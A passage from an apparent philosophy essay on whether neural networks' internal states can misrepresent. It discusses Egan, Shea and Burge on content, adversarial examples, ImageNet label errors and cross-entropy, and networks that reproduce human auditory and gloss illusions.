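Baker and colleagues' next level requires information to be relevant to some goal, or to be in a format that the rest of the system could use. This makes better sense of what the visual system does. Processing an image can't add information about it, so if information were enough, the retina would represent objects at least as well as IT does. The stages between the retina and IT put the information into a more usable form. Only a very complicated decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, while a weighted sum of activity is often enough in IT.

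Misrepresentation is possible at this level. Suppose the face area responds to an electrical socket exactly as it does to a face. If we consider only the information its state carries, the state represents "face or socket" and is correct. But if the area's task is to help people identify one another, its response to the socket is a mistake.

The format can also cause errors. Suppose a unit's activity is between 4 and 6 for faces, and either below 3 or above 7 for sockets. A decoder with two cutoffs could separate them perfectly, but a decoder with only one would have to misclassify some. Baker and colleagues suggest that we can count these errors as misrepresentations if the later stages of the system have the same limitation.

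One researcher may say that the area's task is to find people, another that it is to find anything with two dark spots above a third. In both cases, the researcher has supplied the task, and Baker and colleagues admit that this level provides no way to settle such disagreements. Accuracy conditions that depend on a choice of task look much like Egan's gloss, on which the same edge detector is wrong 10 times or twice, depending on the theorist's interests.

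The most demanding level requires the system to use the information. Researchers can often decode information that has no effect on behaviour, so they have to intervene to test whether the system uses it. Stimulating brain area MT changes a monkey's judgements about which way dots are moving. Stimulating the face area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition. In an artificial network, researchers can alter a state directly and see whether the output changes.

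This lets an explanation connect a misrepresentation to a particular error. If someone's hand closes on empty air, we can look for an internal state that had the same effect as if an object had been there. With the prism glasses, for example, the visual system still carries good information about the cup, but the stages that control the arm respond as they would have before the person put the glasses on. The error is a mismatch between a state's present cause and its usual effect, and we can find it without choosing a decoder.

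The fact that a system uses a state still doesn't settle what the state represents. As Baker and colleagues point out, researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain guides its snap at prey, but they still dispute what that part's states represent. An effect that "would have been apt if an object were there" is the kind of thing Springle calls appropriate or inappropriate, rather than accurate or inaccurate. Causal tests show that a state affects what the system does, but to give the state an accuracy condition, we also need to know what the system is supposed to do.

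### What counts as success in training?

An answer might come from the process that shaped the system. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) propose using networks trained for human tasks to find out why brains work as they do. Suppose networks trained to recognise faces had trouble with upside-down faces, as people do, and networks trained only on other objects did not. This would suggest that people have this trouble because their visual systems are specialised for recognising upright faces.

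Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, describe the logic of such explanations. A network has an architecture, an objective it is trained to meet, and a rule for changing its weights. These correspond roughly to an animal's anatomy, the behaviour that helps it survive and reproduce, and the processes of evolution, development and learning. Both the network and the animal are shaped "as if for a purpose", though neither need be the best possible system for it. We can then explain the responses of IT by saying that an animal needs them to recognise objects. Cao and Yamins add that when neuroscientists say what a brain area represents, they are partly making a claim about its function.

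This seems to bring in accuracy, since a network that succeeds at recognising objects is right about which objects are in the pictures. But a network can succeed at its task without being right about the world, as one of Cao and Yamins' own examples shows. Olshausen and Field trained a network to reproduce its input image while keeping its total activity low. It developed units that responded to edges at particular orientations, much as cells in V1 do. The first half of its training objective compared the output with the image, which is a proximal stimulus. A perfect copy of the image of an Ames room would have satisfied that half whether the room was slanted or rectangular.

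The activity penalty in the objective can favour a worse copy of the image. Suppose the loss is the squared error of the copy plus half of the total activity. A set of responses with a squared error of 1 and an activity of 10 has a loss of 6. Another set, with a squared error of 2 and an activity of 4, has a loss of 4, so training will favour it. The objective therefore explains the units' form as a compromise between fidelity to the image and low activity, and this explanation doesn't require the units to be right or wrong about surfaces.

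The layers of a network trained to recognise objects predict V1 responses better than Olshausen and Field's network does, and its training objective, unlike theirs, concerns things in the environment. But that objective sets a standard of correctness for the network's final answer. An intermediate state may be necessary for a correct label without having an accuracy condition of its own, just as every wheel in a clock helps it show the right time without itself being accurate or inaccurate.

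Evolution further weakens the link with accuracy. Cao and Yamins treat object recognition as a stand-in for the goals that brains evolved to achieve, which amount to useful behaviour. A vole that mistakes every shadow for a hawk's may be very successful by that standard. An explanation by optimisation therefore commits us to some measure of success, but to accuracy only if the system was shaped partly to be right about the world.

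To establish that, we would need to know what vision was shaped for. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko warns against inferring this from what a system can do. A scientist who had never seen a lightbulb might notice that it gives off heat and use a radiator as a model of it. Both get hot when connected to electricity, so their activity may well correlate. But the scientist would have missed that the bulb has a thin filament and glass because its makers designed it to give light, and that the heat is a side effect. Likewise, people can play chess, but human brains did not evolve to play it, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble a network trained only on chess.

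Primates surely evolved to recognise some objects, which makes vision a better case than chess. But Burge and the researchers in active vision disagree about whether primates evolved to describe their surroundings accurately, or to act on them and recognise things only as far as action required. A network trained to name objects can't settle this disagreement, because its designers chose the task, and a good match with IT would not show that they had chosen the right one.

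### Errors that transfer between networks

None of these three routes leads directly to accuracy conditions, but some philosophers think a network's mistakes can't be explained without them. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial examples to argue this against Egan. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, sometimes by changing a single pixel, so that a network confidently mislabels it. To a person, an altered photograph usually looks the same as the original.

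In a passage Facchin quotes, Egan says that a hand may overshoot a cup because the motor system has miscalculated the difference between two positions. Facchin points out that this explains why the hand overshoots further when the error in the calculation is larger. So if mathematical contents are to explain a network's mistakes, the same mistakes should go with the same, or at least similar, mathematical contents.

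Facchin argues that adversarial examples break this link. An image altered to fool one network will often fool another in the same way, even if the second has a different number of layers and different weights. Two networks with the same design and training images also usually end up with different weights, yet they often make the same mistakes. Facchin adds that adversarial examples surprised researchers even though they already knew which type of function these networks compute, having built them to turn an image into a probability for each label.

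Surprise at a network's output proves little, because the weights determine the output for every possible image, but nobody has worked out all of those outputs. In the same way, someone can know all the rules of chess and still not see a checkmate coming.

The fact that mistakes transfer is more interesting, but different numbers can have a relevant relation in common. Suppose that a photograph has a coarse property, s, such as the overall shape of the animal, and a fine property, t, such as a faint texture. In photographs of cats, s is 3 and t is 1, and in photographs of dogs they are −3 and −1. Two networks give each photograph a score, and label it "cat" if the score is positive:

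network A: score = s + 4t

network B: score = 2s + 10t

A photograph of a cat scores 7 in network A and 16 in network B. Lowering t by 2, a change too faint for people to notice, reduces the scores to −1 and −4, and both networks now classify the photograph as a dog. Their weights differ, but both give t more than three times as much weight as s. A third network with a score of 4s + t would go from 13 to 11 and still classify it as a cat. The shared mistake therefore does correlate with a mathematical property, the ratio of the weights.

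Facchin discusses Ilyas and colleagues' (2019) explanation of adversarial examples, which is roughly that these images fool networks that rely on useful but non-robust features. A feature is "useful" if it helps a network choose correct labels, and robust if it still helps after someone has altered the image. Facchin replies that these definitions are only superficially mathematical, because they are meant to capture the ordinary idea of a feature as something that represents a property of things in the world, and because they depend on a human judgement about which images count as similar.

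Judging from her general account, Egan would probably say that this explanation needs facts about the environment but not contents. Certain faint textures usually accompany cats in photographs, training makes different networks sensitive to those textures, and altering the textures then changes the networks' answers. Her ecological component could include all of these facts. Facchin considers this reply and objects that mistakes transfer even between networks with different training sets. But two sets of photographs can share no pictures and still contain the same textures, because cats have the same fur in both.

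Facchin's other example is harder to put in these terms. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images and asked which label a machine would choose. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, while networks do not. A plush toy looks like a tiger, but nobody thinks that it looks to be one. This explanation appeals to what networks and people take things to be. But a standard classifier can only output probabilities for its labels. If there is no label for "resembles a tiger but isn't one", the network can't give that answer, whatever its internal states are like. The design of its output may therefore explain the result without appeal to content. A network that could give both answers and still confused them would be better evidence for Facchin's view.

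As Facchin points out, the calculation explains why both networks answer "dog", but not why "dog" is the wrong answer. A theorist who wants to explain a pattern of mistakes, and not just of outputs, has to say what the right answer would have been. Similarly, Facchin argues that if someone's brain had miscalculated the square root of 75, this would explain their failure to grasp the cup only if the 75 had something to do with the cup, such as its distance. Egan can again put the relation to distance in the ecological component, and she would presumably treat the wrongness of the answer as part of the gloss.

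### A state that ordinarily goes with "same"

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) locates errors inside the network as well as in its answers. Its example is a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, answering "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. Two diamonds with two smiles call for "yes", as do a diamond and a square with a smile and a frown. Two diamonds with a smile and a frown call for "no".

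A simple circuit can solve the task. It checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the expressions match, and answers "yes" if the two checks have the same result. To test whether a trained network works like this, researchers look for a pattern of activity that corresponds to the expression check. They give the network two diamonds and two smiles, then partway through its processing they replace that pattern with the one produced by a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown. Either input alone leads to "yes". If the network works like the circuit, the replacement should change its answer to "no", because the shapes still match but the new pattern is the one for mismatched expressions.

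If such swaps always have the effects that the circuit predicts, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes what changing each part would do. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network passed this test for the circuit. However, the researchers had to look at weighted combinations of units, because the relevant patterns did not belong to separate groups of units.

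Geiger and colleagues require a representation to carry information, help perform the task, and be capable of misrepresenting. Suppose a network matches the circuit except when the faces are a smile and a smirk. In that case, it enters the state it ordinarily enters for matching expressions, and then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network has misrepresented the expressions as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong answer. This account of error is more specific than Facchin's, because researchers could find and replace the state, which should change the answer.

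But Geiger and colleagues themselves point out that a different circuit would fit the network exactly, one whose second check is whether the expressions "match, or are a smile and a smirk". If that circuit is the right description, the network has made no mistake at the second check. This is the disjunction problem again. We can count the state as wrong only if we prefer the simpler circuit, even though it fits the network slightly less well.

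They give two reasons for preferring it. First, the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simpler circuit describes what the network is being pushed towards. Second, simpler circuits may better predict what a network will do with new inputs. The second reason is weak when there is only one exception, because the longer rule makes the same predictions about every other pair and a better one about the smirk. It would be stronger if every new set of faces required another exception.

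We also risk finding any circuit we like. Geiger and colleagues describe an alternative circuit that checks whether the shapes match, works out the whole answer in a separate step, and then copies it to the output. This circuit has no separate check on expressions, but we can still recover one, because if the shapes match and the answer is "yes", the expressions must match too. With enough redescription of this kind, the alternative counts as implementing the original. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions and with no limit on how complicated the redescription may be, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. We could then credit the network with almost any intermediate representation.

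Geiger and colleagues respond that a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases. If a network that learned the task with faces also succeeds with arrows pointing up and down, and uses the same internal state to compare them, there is reason to say that the state represents sameness in general. If the network fails with arrows, the state represents at most sameness among faces. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which finding such states helped predict how networks would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

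These predictions limit what theorists can say about a network, but Egan could probably accept all of them. They concern which state will occur and what it will cause, so she could include them in the theory proper and treat "the expressions are the same" as a gloss. Geiger and colleagues also make her task easier by assuming that the inputs represent shapes and expressions and that the output represents "yes" or "no". The circuit then determines what the states in between represent. If the inputs represented only patterns of pixels, the same circuit would compare those patterns. Since a smile and a smirk differ in their pixels, the network would still be wrong, but about the images instead of the faces.

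## Can labels and training objectives make a network's states right or wrong?

Geiger and colleagues assume that a network's final answers can be right or wrong, and they use that assumption to look for errors inside the network. For a network that names the objects in photographs, the obvious source of this standard is training, in which a program compares each answer with a label. But labels are only people's descriptions of the photographs, and people make mistakes.

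### A husky that most people call a wolf

Networks that name objects usually learn by reducing a loss called cross-entropy. If a network gives a photograph's label probability q, the loss is −ln q. This is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 4.61 when q is 0.01.

Suppose a photograph shows a husky, but 70 per cent of annotators, the people who supply the labels, call it a wolf. The other 30 per cent call it a husky. If the network gives "wolf" a probability of q and "husky" the rest, its average loss over the annotators is:

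−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.7. The average loss is therefore lowest, at 0.61, when the output matches the annotators. An output of 99 per cent "husky" is almost exactly right about the animal, but its average loss is 3.23. If a network started from that output, training would lower its confidence in "husky" to 30 per cent.

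The same holds for any number of labels. If p is the share of annotators who choose a label and q is the probability the network gives it, then, adding over all the labels:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right depends only on how much the annotators disagree. The second is zero if the network's probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label, and positive otherwise, so the ideal output is the distribution of labels given the image. For the confident "husky" output, the two terms are 0.61 and 2.62.

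Most training photographs have only one label each, but this makes little difference. The network is trained on many photographs of wolf-like huskies, and if 70 per cent of them are labelled "wolf", the same average applies unless the network memorises each photograph.

The formula isn't biased against the truth, since the confident "husky" output would have a loss of only 0.01 if every label named the animal correctly. But it scores an output against the label somebody gave, whereas the loss functions in Bayesian models score an estimate against the true size or speed.

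### How often are the labels wrong?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), is the best-known audit of such labels. They examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, using a trained model to flag examples whose labels looked improbable. They then showed each flagged example to five online workers, and counted it as mislabelled if fewer than three agreed with its label. In ImageNet's commonly used test set of 50,000 photographs, the model flagged 5,440 and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.8 per cent of the set. The average across the ten test sets was 3.3 per cent. These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only what the model had flagged. A comparison of several audits, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), estimates the error rate for the ImageNet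 set at about 20 per cent.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 photographs. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that stood out, with suggestions from several models. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8 per cent showed no object from any of the classes. Where several labels would fit, the original one typically came from the search query that had found the photograph.

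One photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from it. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Experts are especially important for checking labels of animals. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that ecologists helped to check 13,450 ImageNet photographs, mostly of wild animals. The audit found that 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90 per cent. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one label in ten is wrong or ambiguous in POPE, a newer test of whether models can tell what objects a picture contains.

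Auditors also disagree with one another. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two complete relabellings of the ImageNet set. They agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of the photographs. For another test set, CIFAR-10, Guo used about 50 votes per image and counted a label as wrong if the most common vote was for something else. By this rule, only 0.8 per cent of the labels were wrong. But voting can expose a careless label and not a mistake that most people make, so the same rule would count "wolf" as the correct label for the husky.

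### When the network is right and the label is wrong

Sometimes a network's answer counts as an error only because the label is false. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 photographs for which no network's answer matched the label. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61 per cent had a false label, compared with 11 per cent of the whole set. For 71 per cent, at least one network named something that was in the photograph.

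Networks also learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled photographs, larger networks matched the original, false labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Volkov and colleagues found something similar when they compared EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet labels, with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. EVA-02 matched the original labels 91 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 73 per cent. But on photographs that showed a single kind of object and had a false label, EVA-02 gave the correct answer 36 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 46 per cent. Training on labels evidently teaches a network something about both how people label photographs and what the photographs show.

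For the husky, an output of 70 per cent "wolf" perfectly forecasts what annotators will say but is a poor judgement of the animal, while an output of 99 per cent "husky" judges the animal very well but is a poor forecast. Whether the network has made an error depends on whether its output is a forecast of the labels or a judgement about the animal, and the probabilities alone don't determine which it is.

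The auditors correct labels by finding out what is in the photograph, so they treat a label as a claim about an animal, with its own accuracy condition. That is a fact about labels and how people use them. The network's output has the same accuracy condition only if something makes that output a claim about the animal too.

### Labels, rendered scenes and hidden patches

Networks can also learn from targets that people haven't supplied. The grey paper with a painted shadow around it reflects 40 per cent of the light but looks white. Three networks could train on a picture of this scene with quite different targets.

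One network learns from human labels. Most annotators will call the paper white because they are subject to the illusion, so training will push the network towards the same mistake.

Another network learns from rendered scenes. A graphics program starts with a description of surfaces and lights and computes the image they would produce, so researchers know the reflectance, depth and shape of the surface shown at each point in the image. If the target reflectance for a sheet of paper in the scene is 0.4, an output of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.16.

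The remaining network uses self-supervised training, which takes the target from the input. Landau and Keren's examples are predicting a hidden patch of an image and predicting the next word of a text. If the patch showing the paper is hidden, the target is 80 units of light. White paper in the shade would also reflect 80 units, so the loss is the same whichever paper is there.

| Target for the grey paper | Source | Is it distal? | What an error is |
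|---|---|---|---|
| "White" | People who look at the picture | Indirectly: it is a judgement about a surface, and may be false | A difference from what annotators say |
| Reflectance of 0.4 | The description of the scene | Yes, although the surface exists only in the program | A difference from the surface's reflectance |
| 80 units of light | The hidden part of the image | No | A difference from the image |

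Some self-supervised training is harder to classify. Landau and Keren also mention contrastive training, which can teach a network to match pictures with text. If people wrote the text, the target depends on human judgement much as a label does.

Training a network on a distal target, such as distance, doesn't guarantee true answers. A box 1 metre wide at a distance of 2 metres casts the same image as a box 2 metres wide at 4 metres. If the two scenes are equally common and the loss is squared error, the best output is 3 metres, with an average loss of 1. An output of 2 or 4 metres would be exactly right half the time but have an average loss of 2. The trained network will therefore be wrong about every such box. Its errors are clearly about distance, because the loss, unlike the one in the husky example, measures how far the output is from the box's distance.

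A network trained to predict hidden patches of an image may need internal states that vary with the reflectance of surfaces, since these would help it predict how a half-hidden sheet of paper continues into the shade. But the loss scores only the predicted patch, so if those states are right or wrong about surfaces, something other than the loss must make them so.

### Purpose, learning and later use

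Philosophers have looked for such a reason in functions. Theories like Dretske's usually base functions on selection. This can be natural selection or another natural process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A trained network didn't evolve, but it has a designer, a history of learning, and often a later use.

The simplest answer is that a network's standard of correctness comes from its designers' purpose, as a thermometer's does. If engineers built the network to identify animals, "wolf" is the wrong output for a husky, whatever the annotators said. But if a company used the same network to predict which dogs will frighten hikers, "wolf" might be the right output. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts what a system was designed to do among its functions, but sets such cases aside because they depend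 on what is in the designer's mind. They can't explain how anything comes to represent in the first place.

Learning might provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function* explains Dretske's account in two steps. At first, an internal state merely correlates with some condition, such as sudden changes nearby. The state then becomes linked to a useful response, such as fleeing, and selection or learning preserves the link because the state correlates with that condition. The state thereby acquires two functions, indicating the condition and causing the response.

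Few networks learn in this order. At the start of training, their internal states usually don't indicate anything useful, and Shea points out that the correlations can develop while training adjusts how the network uses them. Dretske's account fits better when researchers freeze a trained network and train only a new output layer on top, because the frozen states then indicate something before the new layer uses them.

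Shea's own account is broader. A system has what Shea calls a task function if it reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and if evolution, learning from feedback, the survival of an organism or deliberate design explains why. An internal state then represents a condition if the correlation between the two directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. Gross notes that Shea offers this as sufficient for representation in simple, unconscious systems, not as a definition of all representation.

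Shea illustrates this with a robot that moves along a line to a power source. Suppose the source is at position 10. The robot has an internal register that normally matches its position, and it keeps moving until the register reaches 10. If a fault makes the register read 3 too high, the robot stops at 7 and can't recharge. We can explain this failure by saying the register misrepresented the robot's position. But if an earthquake had thrown the robot together by chance, Shea thinks stopping at 7 would at first be neither a success nor a failure. Stopping there would count as a failure only once the robot had recharged at 10 and kept operating as a result.

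How a network is used after training may also matter. Suppose a farmer connects the network to a gate that shuts whenever the output is "wolf". If the gate's successes and failures change the network's weights, the network is still learning, and Shea's account applies. If the network stays the same, the farmer has only given it a new purpose, and the standard of correctness again comes from a person.

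### What did training select for?

These theories are meant to explain why a state has one content and not another. In Landau and Keren's example, a state occurs with dogs and with horses in poor light. Training on labels can explain the state's content better than correlation can. If the poorly lit horses are labelled "horse", classifying one as a dog will produce a high loss, and training will tend to reduce that response. The learned function thus supports the content "dog" over "dog, or horse in poor light".

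But this works only if the annotators recognised the horses. If they mistook them for dogs, training will favour the broader content. The husky raises the same difficulty. Shea's rough test for a state's content asks which correlation, if strengthened, would most improve the system's performance. Suppose there are 100 photographs of wolf-like huskies, 70 labelled "wolf" and 30 labelled "husky". A network that always answers "wolf" matches more labels than one that always answers "husky". Strengthening the correlation between the output and the actual animal would therefore make the network worse at matching labels, which is what training selected for. The test suggests that the output is about what annotators say.

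Shea could reply that the test applies only to natural properties, the sort that figure in causal explanations, and that being a wolf is a better candidate than being something annotators call a wolf. This reply is weak here because the labels are what changed the network's weights, so it would be hard to leave them out of a causal explanation of how the network came to answer as it does.

When annotators are nearly always right, the two contents will rarely differ in accuracy, and there may be no fact about which one the output has. Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind. A frog's visual state might represent a fly or a flying nutritious object, and Shea thinks we have no reason to expect a definite answer for such a simple system. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a network feature represent cats and not cat-shaped things, and that question might not have a definite answer either.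 If every cat-shaped thing in the training photographs was a cat, both contents explain the network's success equally well.

### Layers that no label scores

Labels apply only to a network's output, so it is harder to tell whether the states of hidden layers can be right or wrong. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a network psychologists use to model how people learn categories. Its first layer responds to features such as size and brightness, a hidden layer has units that respond to particular objects, and the output gives a category. Training removes connections that lead to wrong sorting and keeps those that lead to right sorting, so Shea counts correct sorting as one of the network's task functions.

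A hidden unit in ALCOVE correlates with certain features, with a particular object, and with that object's category. Shea argues that it represents the object, because we can best explain how the network sorts things by saying that it goes from features to an object, then to a category. If the hidden unit represented the category too, the explanation would leave out a step.

This allows for errors that never affect the loss. Suppose the network has learned a hidden unit for each of two huskies, Rex and Bella, and a picture of Bella activates the unit for Rex. The output is still "husky", so the loss stays low and training doesn't correct the error. On Shea's account, the unit's activation still misrepresents which dog is in the picture.

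Shea admits that the test of strengthening correlations does not clearly settle this case. Making the unit correlate better with Rex would help the network no more than making it correlate better with huskies in general. The choice between Rex and huskies depends on which description better explains how the network works. A large modern network would be harder still, because its states are often spread over many units and nobody has described its steps as simply as ALCOVE's. Functions acquired by learning can therefore give hidden states a standard of correctness, but only as far as we can explain what the states contribute.

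### A frozen network in a new place

Most networks stop learning before people use them. For example, a network could be trained on accurate labels for wolves and huskies, then frozen and installed in a region with coyotes but no wolves. It would output "wolf" whenever a coyote passed.

If functions come from past learning, these answers are wrong, because "wolf" keeps the content it acquired in training. Shea allows that a system can keep a function it can no longer perform. The network would then be like the sundial moved from London to Sydney. If the local users' purpose sets the standard instead, the answers may be right, because "wolf" works well as a signal for a coyote when the user wants to keep any wild dog away from the sheep.

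Further training on the local animals would gradually give the network a new function, but Shea's account leaves open exactly when the new content would replace the old. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as training did, the resulting network would give the same answer as the trained one to every photograph, but on Shea's account only the trained network could be wrong at first. Shea accepts this consequence because only the trained network's past successes help to explain why it answers as it does.

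Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter condition, under which a state misrepresents only if the mismatch is a failure within the system's own organisation and not just in an observer's judgement. Wu also thinks Dretske's account has a problem with the learning period, because a system can learn to use an indicator only if it is already suitably organised.

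A frozen classifier would probably fail Wu's requirement. During training, a separate program compared its answers with the labels and changed the weights. Once the weights are frozen, a wrong answer has no effect on the network. But the requirement may also be too strict for perception. The visual system can produce the Müller-Lyer illusion for a lifetime without correcting it, although the person can discover the error with a ruler.

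### A low loss and an accurate state

Burge would object to deriving accuracy from training in this way. Graham's *The Function of Perception* quotes at length passages in which Burge describes a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological success, because accuracy is not itself a practical benefit. The same argument seems to apply to a loss, which determines what weights a network ends up with. A low loss is a kind of success, but the confident "husky" output shows that a more accurate answer can have a higher loss.

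Graham agrees that accuracy by itself does nothing for survival, but denies that this prevents it from being a biological function. If a function had to promote survival by itself, almost nothing except surviving and reproducing would qualify. Even pumping blood contributes to survival only through its further effects, and Graham thinks human vision contributes by representing things accurately.

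This reply works when accuracy produces the benefit, as in a network trained on rendered scenes, whose loss falls because its outputs get closer to the true depths. It fails for the husky, where greater accuracy about the animal would raise the loss.

Shea instead holds that appealing to learned functions doesn't reduce misrepresentation to practical failure. The unit for Rex was wrong although the network succeeded, and a network could also represent everything correctly and fail because the farmer's gate had jammed. Learning can even favour frequent errors. Suppose that the training penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed wolf, and that 20 of 100 similar-looking animals are wolves. Answering "wolf" every time gives a total penalty of 80, and answering "husky" every time gives 180. Training will favour "wolf", although that answer is wrong 80 times. Shea can still call these answers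 errors, because the 20 wolves explain why training favoured the response.

One could object that the output means "there is some risk of a wolf", in which case it was correct all 100 times. Shea's treatment of a similar example makes this objection hard to dismiss. Christopher Peacocke imagined an animal that represents a predator as 20 feet away when the predator is 30 feet away, and survives because doing so makes it run faster. Shea replies that if the state is used only for fleeing, and fleeing at that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then the state represents the predator as 30 feet away and is accurate. A state with only one use will tend to have whatever content makes that use successful.

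A second use of the output could show whether it means "wolf" or "some risk of a wolf". Suppose the network first learned to count wolves from feedback on its totals, and an engineer later made it answer "wolf" more readily so that it would also protect the sheep. "Some risk of a wolf" wouldn't explain how the network had learned to count correctly, so the output would still mean "wolf", and the false alarms would be errors even though they were useful.

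Burge could say that counting correctly is just another practical success. Shea's final reply is that cognitive science needs nothing further to explain simple systems. He holds that the difference between a correct state and an incorrect one is a descriptive fact that helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails, and that it needn't be a special psychological norm. Shea allows that Burge may be right to ask for more for a whole person's perceptions and beliefs. Burge explains accuracy, constancy and representation in terms of one another, and doesn't think a successful science of perception needs to reduce them to anything else.

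## Do networks misperceive, or only make errors?

If a programmer swapped two names in a network's list of labels, the network would label every husky "wolf" and every wolf "husky". The labels would be wrong, but the network would process the photographs as before, so nobody would say that it misperceived the animals. Someone who sees grey paper as white because of a painted shadow makes a different kind of error.

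That error has a consistent direction, since the paper looks too light and never too dark. It depends on a particular cue, the soft edge of the shadow, and it comes from a strategy that is usually accurate, treating soft edges as shade. Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2023), in *A deep convolutional neural network trained to infer surface reflectance is deceived*, describe a long-standing view that lightness illusions are by-products of the way vision keeps surfaces looking stable. The swapped labels also produce errors with a consistent direction, but those errors don't depend on a particular cue or come from a usually accurate strategy.

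A network would be a good candidate for misperception if its errors met all three criteria and depended on the cues that mislead people. Sharing our cues isn't necessary, since a bat could presumably mishear in ways that no person does, but it is evidence that the explanation we give for people also applies to the network. The criterion about strategy matters most, but it is also the easiest to dispute, because "gets the world right" assumes that the network's state is about the world.

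### Learning where sounds come from

The clearest case involves hearing. Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, trained networks to locate sounds. A program placed natural sounds and background noise in five virtual rooms and computed what would reach each ear, including echoes from the walls. The training target was the exact position where the program had placed the sound. The best networks had an average horizontal error of 4.4 degrees, not counting confusions of front and back.

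Francl and McDermott then ran classic hearing experiments on the networks. In one, two loudspeakers in different places each play a click, with a very short delay between them. People hear a single click, coming from the loudspeaker that played first. The networks also placed the sound there, although they had never been trained on human answers. At longer delays, people hear two clicks, but the networks gave a position between the loudspeakers because they could report only one position.

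The usual explanation is that the auditory system treats the second click as an echo. An echo that travels 1.7 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 5 milliseconds later and from the wrong direction, so the first sound to arrive is usually the better guide to where the source is. To test this explanation, Francl and McDermott trained new networks in rooms without echoes. The bias towards the first click disappeared, but it largely survived when they instead removed the background noise or replaced the natural sounds with artificial ones. This is unusually direct evidence for the third criterion, because the error disappeared along with the condition that makes the strategy useful. The same experiment can't be done with people, because they can't be raised without echoes.

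Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, extended this work with a network that outputs a probability distribution over positions. A simplified version of its loss, for a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is:

loss = log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

If the network's mean is 10 degrees from the true position, y, the loss is about 3.6 when σ is 5, 2.8 when σ is 10 and 3.1 when σ is 20. The loss is lowest when σ matches the error, so training pushes the network's uncertainty to match the size of its errors. People located tones and bursts of noise, then bet between 1 and 5 cents on each answer. Across conditions, the network's biases correlated with people's at 0.99, and its confidence correlated with their bets at 0.94.

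A network can learn to locate sounds without being given their positions. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* (Chu, Luk and Goodman, 2025) simulates a listener with a crude built-in circuit that can only tell left from right. Suppose a sound is 40 degrees to the right and the network estimates 30. The listener turns 30 degrees, the circuit indicates that the sound is still to the right, and the network raises its estimate. After training, the average error was 2.7 degrees. But if the circuit's "straight ahead" is off by 5 degrees, the network's estimates end up off by 5 degrees too. The training signal doesn't reveal this error, just as false labels don't reveal the errors of a network trained on them. Here, however, the error has a consequence that doesn't depend on any annotator, because the listener turns to the wrong place.

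### Gloss without labels

Networks can also reproduce human errors without being trained to report any property of the environment. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, used 10,000 computer-generated pictures of bumpy surfaces, some shiny and some matte. One type of network learned, without gloss labels, to compress each picture into ten numbers and to predict each pixel from those numbers and the preceding pixels. Another type learned from correct labels to classify the surfaces as shiny or matte.

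To measure the gloss each network assigned to a picture, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the network's ten-number codes for shiny and matte surfaces. The classifier was right more than 99 per cent of the time for both networks. They then asked 20 people to rate the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The unsupervised network, which was trained without gloss labels, predicted 84 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The surfaces' actual reflectance predicted 73 per cent, and the supervised network predicted 40 per cent.

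People usually see bumpier surfaces as glossier, even when the material is the same. The unsupervised network reproduced the general pattern of people's errors in 18 of 20 sequences of increasingly bumpy surfaces. Its median R² was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The supervised network's median R² was −1.45, much worse than guessing the average. Storrs and colleagues deliberately picked sequences on which the two networks disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how much the networks would differ on ordinary surfaces.

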